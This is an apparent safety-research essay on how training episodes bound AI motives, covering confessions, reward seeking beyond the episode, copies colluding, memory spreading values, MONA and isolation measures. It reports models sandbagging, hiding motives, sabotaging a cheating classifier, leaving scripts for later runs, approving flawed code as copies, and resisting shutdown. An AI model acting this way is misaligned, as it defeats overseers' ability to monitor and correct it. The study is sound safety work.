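If the orchestrator takes one step and its subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps, because only the longest subagent run is added to the orchestrator's step. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents reduces the total to 16. Adding another subagent for an unnecessary five-step job doesn't change the total, so this limit discourages slow teams without discouraging unnecessary work done in parallel.

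Kimi says in its announcement that the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. Zhang reports limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts, the orchestrator and its subagents scored 79.0, compared with 72.7 for K2.5 working alone, and reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, they scored 78.4, compared with 60.6. But a single agent that discarded old text when its context filled up scored 74.9, so most of the BrowseComp gain may come from giving the model more context space rather than from coordination.

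The orchestrator's incentivized episode is the whole project, including everything the subagents do. The subagents have no incentivized episode during this training, because no reward updates them. This separation ends at release, since the subagents in Moonshot's tests of the finished system run on K2.5 itself. The same weights, rewarded in training for the success of whole projects, then control both the orchestrator and the subagents.

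### A confession with its own reward

Developers can also split a single instance's work into two episodes. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers the user. It is then instructed to list the requirements its answer should have met, say whether it met them, and report any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this *confession* for honesty, and the score never changes the reward for the answer.

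Influence runs forward, because the confession is about the answer, but credit doesn't run back. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where a cheat can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained by cheating. Suppose cheating earned the answer a reward of 1. An honest admission convinces the confession's judge 90 per cent of the time, and a false denial fools it half the time:

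| What counts towards the confession's update | Admit | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| Only the confession's own reward | **0.9** | 0.5 |
| Both rewards, with the answer's reward withdrawn after an admission | 0.9 | **1.5** |

The boundary also has to keep the confession's reward from counting towards the answer. Otherwise, the model might learn to misbehave in ways that are easy to admit. Barak and colleagues expect blatant, deliberate misbehaviour to be the easiest to prove in a confession, so the model could be rewarded for answers that contain it.

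OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That figure appears to include cases where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of the failures to confess came from confusion about what had gone wrong. In another experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge to score both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, for example by labelling sentences with false word counts, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

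The method works best on a model that cares only about the reward for each output, because admitting bad behaviour doesn't lower that reward. Developers can use confessions to find and correct bad behaviour, so a model that wanted to keep its goals beyond the episode would have a reason to lie. In one relevant test, the model reads a warning that developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50 per cent, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the cases counted as failures, however, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to avoid the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, which makes them weak evidence of concealment.

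### Copies that act alike

Separate rewards don't make copies independent. Suppose two copies play a game in which cooperating costs a copy 1/2 and gives the other copy 1, as in the game against one's past self, except that both now choose at once. If one copy cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the first earns on average

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}p$$

A standard policy-gradient update treats the other copy's probability of cooperating, $q$, as fixed. Raising a copy's own probability, $p$, then lowers its reward by half the increase, so training favours defection. But the copies have the same weights, so $q$ always equals $p$, and each copy's average reward is $p/2$, which rises with cooperation. The update does not account for this because each copy samples its action independently. If the copies shared their random numbers, they would always make the same choice.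 Cooperating would then earn 1/2 and defecting 0, so the same algorithm would reinforce cooperation.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose environment depends on their own policy. It proves that agents that learn by estimating the value of actions, as Q-learning does, can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In the game above, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating whatever the shared probability is, so only constant defection is ratifiable. The paper also shows that in some other cases the agent normally can't settle on any policy.

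These results describe what the updates favour, but a trained model may reason differently when it meets a copy. Philosophers call this situation the twin prisoner's dilemma. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its "logical control". An agent that reasons this way compares 1/2 for joint cooperation with 0 for joint defection, and cooperates. It can do this even if it wants only its own reward and doesn't count the other copy as itself.

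Per-instance myopia doesn't rule out coordinated behaviour. Two copies that review each other's code might each want only to get their own work approved. If each expects the other to reason as it does, both may approve flawed code without exchanging a message, so cutting the channels between them would not prevent this. An overseer also can't easily use the reward to control whether the copies reason this way. Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an overseer scores actions by their expected value, the agent's behaviour depends in some situations on how the overseer reasons about such problems and in others on how the agent does.

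There is little evidence that current models cooperate with copies for this reason. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) had four models play the prisoner's dilemma against themselves. The larger ones cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". With the labels "Circle" and "Square", all four played an unsteady mixture of the two. The wording seems to have mattered more than playing against a copy. A clearer test would use neutral labels and tell the model that its partner is an exact copy in some games and a different model in others. If the model cooperated only with the copy, that would suggest it was relying on the two of them to act alike.

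## Does a trained model respect the boundary that training drew?

Scoring each copy on its own work favours copies that act in their own interest, but a trained model may draw the boundary between itself and others elsewhere. A coding agent that has learned to seek high reward, for example, might seek it only for its current attempt, for every instance that runs on its weights, or for every model with its name. *On-episode reward seeking* means seeking reward only for the current episode, while *beyond-episode reward seeking* means also seeking it for other episodes or instances.

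The difference shows when a developer asks the agent for a filter to catch cheating in later training runs. An on-episode seeker writes a good filter if that earns reward now, whereas a beyond-episode seeker has a reason to write one that misses some cheating.

Mallen co-wrote a LessWrong post of 12 March 2026 on whether on-episode or beyond-episode reward seekers are more likely. The post treats beyond-episode seekers as essentially schemers, because they would cooperate across instances and hide their motives to stay deployed. An on-episode seeker would lose nothing if its developers later withdrew it, so it would probably admit its motives in a test that rewarded honesty.

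### Why the scope might start wide

The post gives two reasons why a model may enter reinforcement learning with a broad idea of itself. The text it learned from usually refers to an AI by its model name, not as one of thousands of running copies. Character training, which gives a model a consistent personality, is then meant to establish a stable identity that all instances share. If most reinforcement learning comes after this, the "self" whose reward the model learns to pursue may be the weights, or everything called Claude.

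Whether training narrows that scope depends on whether episodes interact. The post argues this in words, but a simple formula makes it easier to see. Let the model value

$$U = r_{\text{own}} + w\,r_{\text{other}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the reward for its own episode, $r_{\text{other}}$ is another instance's reward, and $w$ is how much it cares about that instance. An on-episode seeker has $w = 0$. If helping costs the model $c$ and gains the other instance $b$, the model helps when $wb > c$. In isolated episodes $b$ is zero, so every value of $w$ leads to the same actions and the same reward, and training has nothing to penalise.

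Now suppose two instances share a codebase and the developer scores each on its own subtask. By helping, the first lowers its chance of success from 80 to 70 per cent and raises the other's from 40 to 90. It helps if $w$ is above 0.2. With these invented numbers, three kinds of reward seeker earn:

| Kind of model | Reward in isolated episodes | Reward when episodes interact | Behaviour when it expects no more updates |
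|---|---|---|---|
| On-episode | 0.8 | 0.8 | Does its own work |
| Beyond-episode, without concealment | 0.8 | 0.7 | Helps the other instance |
| Beyond-episode, with concealment | 0.8 | 0.8 | Helps the other instance |

Interaction lets training penalise a wide scope only if the model acts on that scope, so training may leave a little concern for others in place. If no opportunity in training requires giving up less reward than the one above, a model with $w = 0.1$ never gives up reward to help during training. After release, it might find a way to bring the other instance 0.5 by giving up only 0.01, and it would then help.

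Mallen and his co-author expect interaction between episodes to become more common as agents share codebases and developers train on confessions. A model that seeks reward beyond its own episode might refuse to confess to a trick so that other instances could keep using it, and it would lose reward for refusing. It might also waste steps on tampering with an evaluator or leaving clues for future episodes. When Mallen and his co-author published their post, they thought that training mostly lacked these pressures. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, presumes that newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol have had multi-agent training.

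Multi-agent training narrows the scope of a model's goals only if the developer scores each instance separately, as the post predicts for subtasks. A shared reward would favour a model that also tries to help the other instances.

### Changing the goal or hiding it

Once a wide scope starts to reduce reward, training can either replace it with a narrow one or teach the model to hide it. The post argues that replacement is easier for several reasons. Both kinds of model already seek reward, so a small change in what the model counts as "self" could be enough. Hiding takes extra reasoning, and a model that hides its scope may lose reward through mistakes, such as wrongly concluding that training has ended. It also constantly has chances to act on its motive during training. An AI that sought paperclips would find none worth having there, but a beyond-episode seeker can help another instance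 straight away, and each time it does, training pushes against its motive.

On the other hand, a reward seeker already has to understand how its developers judge it, which is much of what concealment requires. Developers also tend to discard models that misbehave in tests, which favours models that hide their tendency to misbehave.

If a near-future deployed model is a reward seeker, the main author tentatively gives a 55 per cent chance that it is an on-episode seeker, 25 per cent that it is a beyond-episode seeker that conceals its motives during training, and 20 per cent that it is a beyond-episode seeker that doesn't. The author leans towards on-episode seeking mainly because near-future models will probably be poor at concealment, their sense of self seems easy to change, and some interaction between training episodes is likely.

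The post also suggests that notes could turn an on-episode seeker into a beyond-episode one. In the formula, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.1 changes none of the choices in the shared-codebase example, so the shift doesn't reduce the current episode's reward and an on-episode seeker has no reason to resist it. An instance that follows a note such as "don't report this shortcut, because we all rely on it" loses no reward when nobody asks about the shortcut, and may pass the same attitude on. Many small shifts could add up to a large one after most of the developer's tests are over. Continued training during deployment might counteract this if it penalises instances for neglecting their own work.

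### Thin evidence from behaviour

As evidence for the wide scope, Mallen and his co-author cite a transcript from a model trained to exploit flawed rewards. The model was asked to write instructions for a classifier that detects such exploits, and it reasoned about how to weaken the instructions subtly. The classifier would never judge that episode, so the sabotage couldn't have been aimed at that episode's reward. But researchers had deliberately trained the model to cheat, although they used training environments from production. The model might have sabotaged the classifier because it had learned to act like a saboteur, rather than to increase other instances' reward.

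As evidence for the narrow scope, the post mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the instance. This evidence is also weak, because many characters in human writing dread an ending.

OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provide a more natural case. Some of them prepared scripts to send information to others after their own runs had ended, which brought them no reward. Schoen thinks the most important thing to understand in any further investigation is the cases where agents didn't act like simple on-episode reward seekers. These cases could reflect a wide scope or a habit of teamwork from training with collaboration tools.

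### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, directly changed what "I" refers to by fine-tuning five open models on statements about its meaning. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The statements specified when that self would continue or end, and another model checked that none expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement. They then gave the fine-tuned models hypothetical choices and sampled responses to most of the choices 64 times.

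After training, the models were more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete every copy of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, and those that identified with the instance rejected having their process ended 52 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell, so the training didn't make the models more defensive in general.

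The next table gives the average percentage of answers across the five models:

| What "I" refers to | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts shutdown if an identical deployment takes over | Approves an unneeded copy of itself | Trains its successor as its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | Under 1 | 47 | 15 | 4 |
| Instance | 0 | 11 | 24 | 10 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 53 | 11 |
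| Family | 39 | 74 | 42 | 48 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 43 | 44 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 45 | 43 |

Models that identified with more than a single instance were more willing to accept the shutdown of one deployment, but also more willing to approve copies. Those that identified with the instance rarely agreed to be replaced. A model can therefore have a narrow identity without being myopic. If it identifies with its process, it may prefer that the process continue, whereas an on-episode reward seeker has no preferences about what happens after its reward is settled.

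Hao and Ho regard the approval of copies as their most important result for alignment, but more than half of the increase also appeared when the copy was of an unrelated system. With the weights identity, for example, approval rose by 38 points for the model's own deployment and by 29 points for the unrelated one. Only the difference, 9 points in this case, reflects a stronger preference for itself.

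The successor results are also hard to interpret. When the models chose training data for a successor, those with the instance identity gave extra weight to that identity in 69 per cent of answers, though no successor could be the same instance. In another test, models nearly always preferred a successor that kept their own goal, family or preferences. Hao and Ho conclude that these choices were aimed at self-continuation rather than at spreading a belief. But the untrained models made much the same choices in the version about preferences, so training on a self-concept can't explain the result there.

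The models that Hao and Ho had not trained almost never identified an identical deployment as themselves, which counts somewhat against the idea that ordinary training leaves a wide sense of self. But they sometimes approved an unneeded copy of their own deployment and never approved an unneeded copy of an unrelated system, so a model can favour a copy even while denying that the copy is itself. All the choices were hypothetical, none involved reward, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. The study therefore shows that self-descriptions can change stated preferences, but it does not show that they change whose reward a model pursues.

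Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues likewise claim in *The Artificial Self* (2026) that a model's picture of itself affects how it behaves. According to *Literature Review*, a published summary of the paper, changing the boundary of a model's identity can affect how likely it is to act harmfully as much as changing its stated goals does. *Persona self replication experiment* describes a related method, in which a model rates how it would feel about switching to each of seven identities. These ratings measure which description the model prefers, but it could act on a different one.

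### Goals without an end date

A model can care about later events without having a wide sense of self, as the model that wanted gold coins forever did. Carlsmith argues that goals don't have time limits by default, so making a model indifferent to what happens after the episode takes extra work.

He also worries that his emphasis on episodes makes them seem a more natural unit for motives than they are. A model may learn to finish a job within 100 clicks, and it isn't obvious how that limit translates into days once the model works with people who take a week to reply. Other goals stay within the episode without being defined by time. For example, a model whose only goal is to answer honestly has no reason to influence what happens after it answers.

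Developers may want a model to have longer-term goals, and they could train it on month-long episodes. Carlsmith thinks this would make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model would get used to reasoning about distant consequences and learn to predict them better. It would then already be able to do much of the thinking that a long-term goal requires. He also has a hazy intuition, which he can't justify, that such a model would more readily drop the time limit on its goals altogether.

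Developers could also keep episodes short and base rewards on an overseer's forecasts. How far ahead the model learns to look then depends on which consequences the overseer considers, rather than on episode length. As an alternative, Carlsmith mentions an agent that takes its long-term goal from the user's instructions but is never directly rewarded in training for achieving such goals. Such an agent could still behave in some of the ways that make schemers dangerous.

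### Conclusions that outlive the chat

A model could also widen its scope by thinking about its values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses *value systematization*, Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Some people do this when they move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism.

The essay gives the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, so no sharp boundary separates a person's future self from other people. He then argued that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about anyone else's. An instance could reason similarly about the next session, which has the same weights and may have the same notes. The March post similarly speculates that an AI might come to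 see the distinction between episodes as arbitrary.

An agent with persistent memory can save such a conclusion for later instances to build on. Developers may encourage the process. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will reflect on its core values until it endorses them as its own. According to the essay, systematization can be desirable because it can extend concern to neglected groups, but its outcome is hard to predict.

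Carlsmith doubts that human philosophy tells us much about what AI systems will do. Many people do demanding work without systematising their values, and people who do reflect often still choose short-term goals. If a model's motives mostly concern the task at hand, reflection might only make those motives more consistent.

### Why narrow scopes might hold

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, May 2026) suggests that instances might stay selfish because good performance in training came only from fairly immediate consequences. Many models that seek such performance should therefore have little interest in what happens years later. A Redwood Research post of 28 March 2026 argues that training would remove any regard for other episodes' reward, because such regard makes a model willing to give up some reward now. By the formula above, this holds only where training lets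 the model trade current reward for reward in other episodes and the model does so.

The unit a model optimises over could even be narrower than an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AI systems that care only about the return on a single action, which might be less likely to attempt a takeover because they don't optimise over the whole episode.

Mallen doesn't expect narrow motives to stay stable throughout deployment. An instance may notice that it no longer receives rewards and start to wonder what it wants. A single ambitious instance might also recruit selfish ones by promising them reward. The selfish instances could then take part in a long-term plan while caring only about their own episode.

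A third possibility is that the model has no unit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes the argument that odd behaviour outside training comes from a bundle of leftover habits, not from seeking any goal. A reply there calls this empirically wrong and says that evidence against it is growing across models. If the argument is right about some models, we can't predict their behaviour by asking whose reward they seek.

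### Measuring the scope

An experiment could estimate $w$ by letting trained models choose whether to give up some of their own reward to raise someone else's. A developer would first train copies of one starting model, some in isolated episodes and others in shared projects with separate scores. If a trained copy gives up 5 points to raise the other side's reward by 50 but not to raise it by 20, its $w$ lies between 0.1 and 0.25.

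The recipient would vary among an instance with the same weights, a later version, and an unrelated model with the same need. A generally helpful model would help all three, while one that identifies with its weights would favour the first. An on-episode seeker would help none unless helping also raised its own reward.

To detect concealment, the developer would also vary whether the model expects an update to follow its choice. A prompt alone might not change that expectation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) trains contrasting beliefs about the grader into models, and a similar method could instil beliefs about whether training continues. If training in shared projects really narrows the scope, $w$ should stay near zero even when the model believes that no more updates will come. If $w$ rises, the model had learned to hide its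 concern for other instances. To test whether memory widens the scope again, the developer would repeat the experiment after many sessions with shared notes and compare the results with those from copies whose notes were deleted.

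## How can episode boundaries be restored in practice?

A developer who doesn't know whether a model cares about other episodes can still limit how one episode can affect the next, or limit which later results count toward the reward in training.

### A clean start for every run

The most direct way to stop one run from influencing another is to build a new environment for each run, with its own storage and with access keys that stop working when the run ends. In training and testing, the only significant drawback is the computing time, because developers seldom want one run to help another. In ordinary work, separate storage has the further drawback of stopping an agent from reusing a program that took an earlier run a long time to build. A reasonable compromise is a cache that every run can read but only the developer can fill.

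Isolation fails when the developer overlooks something that the runs share, as OpenAI did in July 2026 with its package service. Access keys that expired with each run would probably have kept later agents from getting back into the service. A developer can test for such gaps by having one run write a random string everywhere it can and later runs search for it. This would find forgotten storage, but it might miss fainter signals, such as a package that loads faster because an earlier run fetched it.

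### Memory limited by project and date

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has had memory limited by both project and time since early 2026. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) describes memories that apply to a single code repository and expire after 28 days. Copilot now also stores personal preferences, which follow a user from one repository to another. When it asks permission to save something, it shows whether the entry will be a preference visible only to that user or a fact visible to every contributor to the repository, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

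The expiry date is a weak protection because notes that stay in use may never reach it. According to GitHub's documentation, *Copilot Memory*, the 28 days apply to unused entries, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot checks an entry and uses it. A false note that agents rely on every week could therefore last indefinitely, while a correct note about a rare emergency disappears. A fixed lifetime is better for stopping notes that spread because agents keep following them. In the earlier example of a value spreading through notes, one reader in ten copied the note, so deleting each note after nine sessions had read it would make the value die out. But a fixed lifetime also removes useful notes, so agents have to relearn what was in them.

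Copilot's other protection is to check memories before using them. At the start of a session, the software loads the repository's most recent memories and, according to GitHub (2026), prompts the agent to compare each one with the code it cites. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should store a correction. This check can miss inaccurate memories, so GitHub overstated its effect in the March announcement by claiming that Copilot never uses stale or inaccurate context. For example, the coding agent's note that the payment tests fail at random would cite real tests, and their code might not contradict the note even if it were wrong. The agent would have to run the tests several times to find out.

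Deleting a memory can also take more steps than users expect. If an administrator turns off Copilot's memory for a repository, Copilot stops reading and storing facts there, but the old facts remain. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud only downvotes it. Someone has to delete it in GitHub's settings to remove it permanently, and deleting a repository fact removes it for the whole team.

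### Reviewing notes and going back

When memory is stored as readable notes, a person or another model can check it for problems. In a Redwood Research essay on the spread of values through memory, Mallen suggests asking the model itself whether its memory shows signs of such spread, and tracking how often agents refer to each note. The model may not report a value it has come to share, so he also suggests monitoring with a copy of the same model that has no access to the memory.

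Such a monitor would be good at catching the note about the payment tests, since it would have no reason to believe the excuse for skipping them. But it would also lack the background that explains some odd-looking actions, so it would miss some problems and raise some false alarms. It also needs more compute, because it can't reuse the working agent's calculations. Giving it the agent's memory would solve this, but the agent could then use that memory to persuade the monitor to cooperate, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out.

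If the notes have gone wrong, the developer can delete them or return to an earlier version. Mallen notes that this is nearly always possible when a system started out well. He also suggests keeping several separate memories, or running some instances with none. But his list of measures that might remove much of the risk with few drawbacks includes only the model's own help, repeated audits and the monitor without memory. Leaving out the other measures makes sense, because splitting or deleting memory removes much of its usefulness.

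A rollback has to cover everything that changed together. When OpenAI erased its agents' message board in July, it left the model's weights unchanged, so the model may have kept a learned tendency to use a message board. Conversely, if a developer restored old weights but kept recent notes, those notes could still influence the restored model. Neither kind of rollback undoes actions outside the system, such as sending an email or damaging a customer database. The restored version is also known to be safe only to the extent that its earlier tests showed.

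Frozen weights prevent one user's session from changing the model that other users talk to, but an agent can still learn through its notes, and the weights stay frozen only until the next release. The continual-learning essay describes a plausible future in which AI companies keep systems that learn without limits mostly inside the company and frequently release tested snapshots of them, though it expresses uncertainty about how likely this is. Customers would then get some of what the internal system had learned without using a model whose weights changed from day to day. The company's own staff would still be working with the less predictable version.

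### Holding back deployment data

A developer can wait and filter the records of a model's work with users before training on them. The payment fault was discovered three days after the agent caused it. A developer who trained on the logs every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, would have rewarded Monday's work long before the discovery. One who waited six weeks could have left that work out of the training data.

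Waiting before training suits imitation of good examples better than the policy gradient method that Cursor uses for Tab, because that method needs fresh data. Waiting also lengthens the incentivized episode if the developer drops Monday's session from the training data because of what customers experienced on Thursday. To keep the boundary, reviewers would have to judge the session by what the agent did at the time. They could reject it because the agent skipped tests without good evidence, whether or not a customer ever noticed.

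If the agent learns by saving text, the developer can also filter the saved text. Harmful material that arrived in small pieces may appear together there. If the agent learns by updating its weights, there is no saved text to check.

### Where the credit should stop

For agents that work on long tasks, the return can stop when the developer scores the finished task, so rewards from later tasks never enter the update. A fixed end also avoids a complication of sliding windows, in which every action gets credit for the next few steps, wherever it falls in the task. If each day's work gets credit for the following day's results, Monday's choices adapt to how the agent will act on Tuesday, and Tuesday's choices adapt to Wednesday's reward. Wednesday's reward therefore indirectly affects Monday's choices. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect effect to be milder than the effect of rewarding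 the whole period, but hard to predict.

Shortening the credit window can have serious drawbacks, as it did for the online shopping agents that Jiang and colleagues trained. The limit also fails if the developer chooses between whole models by their results on later tasks, because this selection reintroduces the later results that the training updates excluded.

The same limit suits training for memory. A summary that carries a job across a compaction should still get credit for the finished job. But for notes meant to outlast the job, the developer can score each note for accuracy and clarity when the agent writes it, and keep the success of later jobs out of the reward. The model then gets less practice at judging which facts will still matter in a month, but training also stops favouring notes that survive because they discourage deletion. A judge fitted to the results of later sessions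 would undo this by bringing those results back into the reward.

Keeping retention out of training requires similar care with forecasts. Retention also has to stay out of the choice between versions, or the company will select the version that brings people back. Ignoring it completely would be a mistake, though, because a delayed measure showed Pinterest that its short-term signal was harming less active users. The company could use retention only as a minimum standard for release, with one team checking it and telling the people choosing between versions only which ones passed. The company would give up some growth, and a manager with access to the full figures could easily defeat the arrangement.

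### Approval by foresight

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, which rewards each step partly on an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that were so easy that bad code could pass them. When the same rewards counted only for the step that earned them, the model received less reward but wrote code that did better on separate, thorough tests. In another setting, an agent on a grid could block a camera to get rewarded for pushing two boxes into a hole instead of one. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's published data that agents cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer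 with one trained on examples. The best version again led to no cheating, but the agent did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. This is weak evidence about learned overseers, because an agent that rarely finishes has few chances to cheat, and Heath mostly ran each variant once, for at most 3,072 training steps instead of about a million.

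The method stops working if the overseer looks at outcomes. In the third setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected them. The researchers tried having a frozen model make the decision from each summary, and rewarded the summary based on the result. The model writing the summaries learned to hint at nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to the hints. CollabLLM has the same weakness, because it scores a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation with the chatbot itself. Farquhar and colleagues think such simulations remove most of MONA's safety benefit.

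MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the overseer, so the developer has to make each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in it. Nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. And the agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. For example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer judging by foresight would have marked it down. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring rather than use MONA on the systems of the time, because they expected people to notice and fix cheating before it did catastrophic harm.

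### The sealed room

Boxed Myopic AI, the theoretical agent described at the start, combines both kinds of limit more strictly than any of these measures. Nothing can leave the room during an episode, and opening the door ends the episode with no further reward. Cohen and colleagues specify a room that blocks every known way for information to escape, and a computer with no outside connection and an operating system mathematically proved correct. A time limit ends the episode if the operator never leaves. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions for the agent to learn from, and these episodes become rarer as the agent has less left to learn.

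The proof that the agent becomes harmless relies on three assumptions:

- The true workings of the world, and the mentor's way of choosing actions, are among the possibilities that the agent considers from the start. This is what makes the design impossible to run, since the agent would have to simulate the entire world many times over.
- Harmful models of the world need more memory than the true one, as described earlier. As indirect support, Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments.
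- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Even then, the guarantee only covers the agent's behaviour after some unknown number of episodes. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, reaches the same conclusion about the agent but concedes that it isn't practical.

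The agent might still give the operator a convincing but wrong answer, because its reward depends only on the operator's opinion. It could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. But an operator who must ignore the agent's output to stay safe gets no use from it. A coding agent in such a room could write a new login system but couldn't install it, test it with live services or fix it when a customer complained.

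### Testing a system that keeps changing

If a product needs memory or continued training, its developer can't rely on a single test before release. A test of the fresh agent would have missed the refund habit that Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent picked up later. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that testers should study the different ways a system can develop through use. They propose the following steps:

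1. Testers give many copies of the system long series of sessions. They write some in advance, have simulated users react to the system in others, and in some let the system choose what to do next.
2. At regular intervals, they switch off the system's learning and test both what it can do and what it tends to do. Without the pause, the system could learn from the tests.
3. They use the results to train a monitor that takes a system's current state and upcoming inputs and predicts how its behaviour will change.
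4. After release, the developer pauses learning or rolls it back if the monitor predicts trouble or can no longer make reliable predictions.

The tests have to be broad because learning can have odd side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that started to bring up goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality. The tests also have to be frequent. Testing 40 copies every ten sessions over 100 sessions takes 400 rounds of tests, whereas a fixed model needs only one.

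Pacchiardi and colleagues haven't tried the full scheme, and they identify two ways it could fail. Tiny differences between two systems' experiences might grow until the systems behave very differently, as small errors grow in weather forecasts. Or a system might have several stable patterns of behaviour, of which the tests reveal only the harmless ones. A single bad case would show that either problem exists, but no number of good cases can rule it out. They therefore recommend designing systems that are easier to predict, for instance by limiting how much a system can learn between tests.

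Cursor has described testing each Composer checkpoint before release, and OpenAI has added tests for sycophancy. These tests cover the model but not the notes that build up around it later. Writing in 2025, Mallen knew of no leading AI company whose safety policy or published research addressed the spread of values through memory.

### The coding agent's week with boundaries

For the agent that replaced the shop's login system, a developer and the firm could treat each crossing differently:

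| What crosses | Does the job need it? | A workable limit | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries within a session | Yes | Credit them only for the result of this job | Less training in writing notes for later jobs |
| Notes from Monday to Friday | Yes | Keep them in this project and delete them when the job ends | The next job has to rediscover useful facts |
| Code in the shared repository | Yes | Have someone review it before others build on it | Waiting for the review |
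| Changes to the live customer database | Only at the end | Let the agent work on a copy, and have a person apply the final change | Staff time, and faults that the copy doesn't reveal |
| Access keys | Not after each session | Issue new keys for each session | Some extra administration |
| Logs that train the next model | No | Leave them out, or delay and filter them | Fewer realistic training examples |
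| Whether the firm renews its subscription | No | Keep it out of rewards and the choice of version | A possible loss of revenue |

The agent could keep its notes from day to day without causing Thursday's failure if a second instance, with no access to those notes, ran every test on Monday night, including the payment tests. This would require one extra test run, and it would have found the failures before the agent uploaded its changes on Wednesday.

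The new login system itself has to outlast the week, because it is what the firm paid for. The agent's code will affect customers, programmers and other agents for years, and no reset can prevent this without undoing the job. The developer can still settle the reward on Friday, using a complete set of tests that the agent can't change. Training would then give the agent no credit for its code's later effects, such as making the firm dependent on the agent for repairs.
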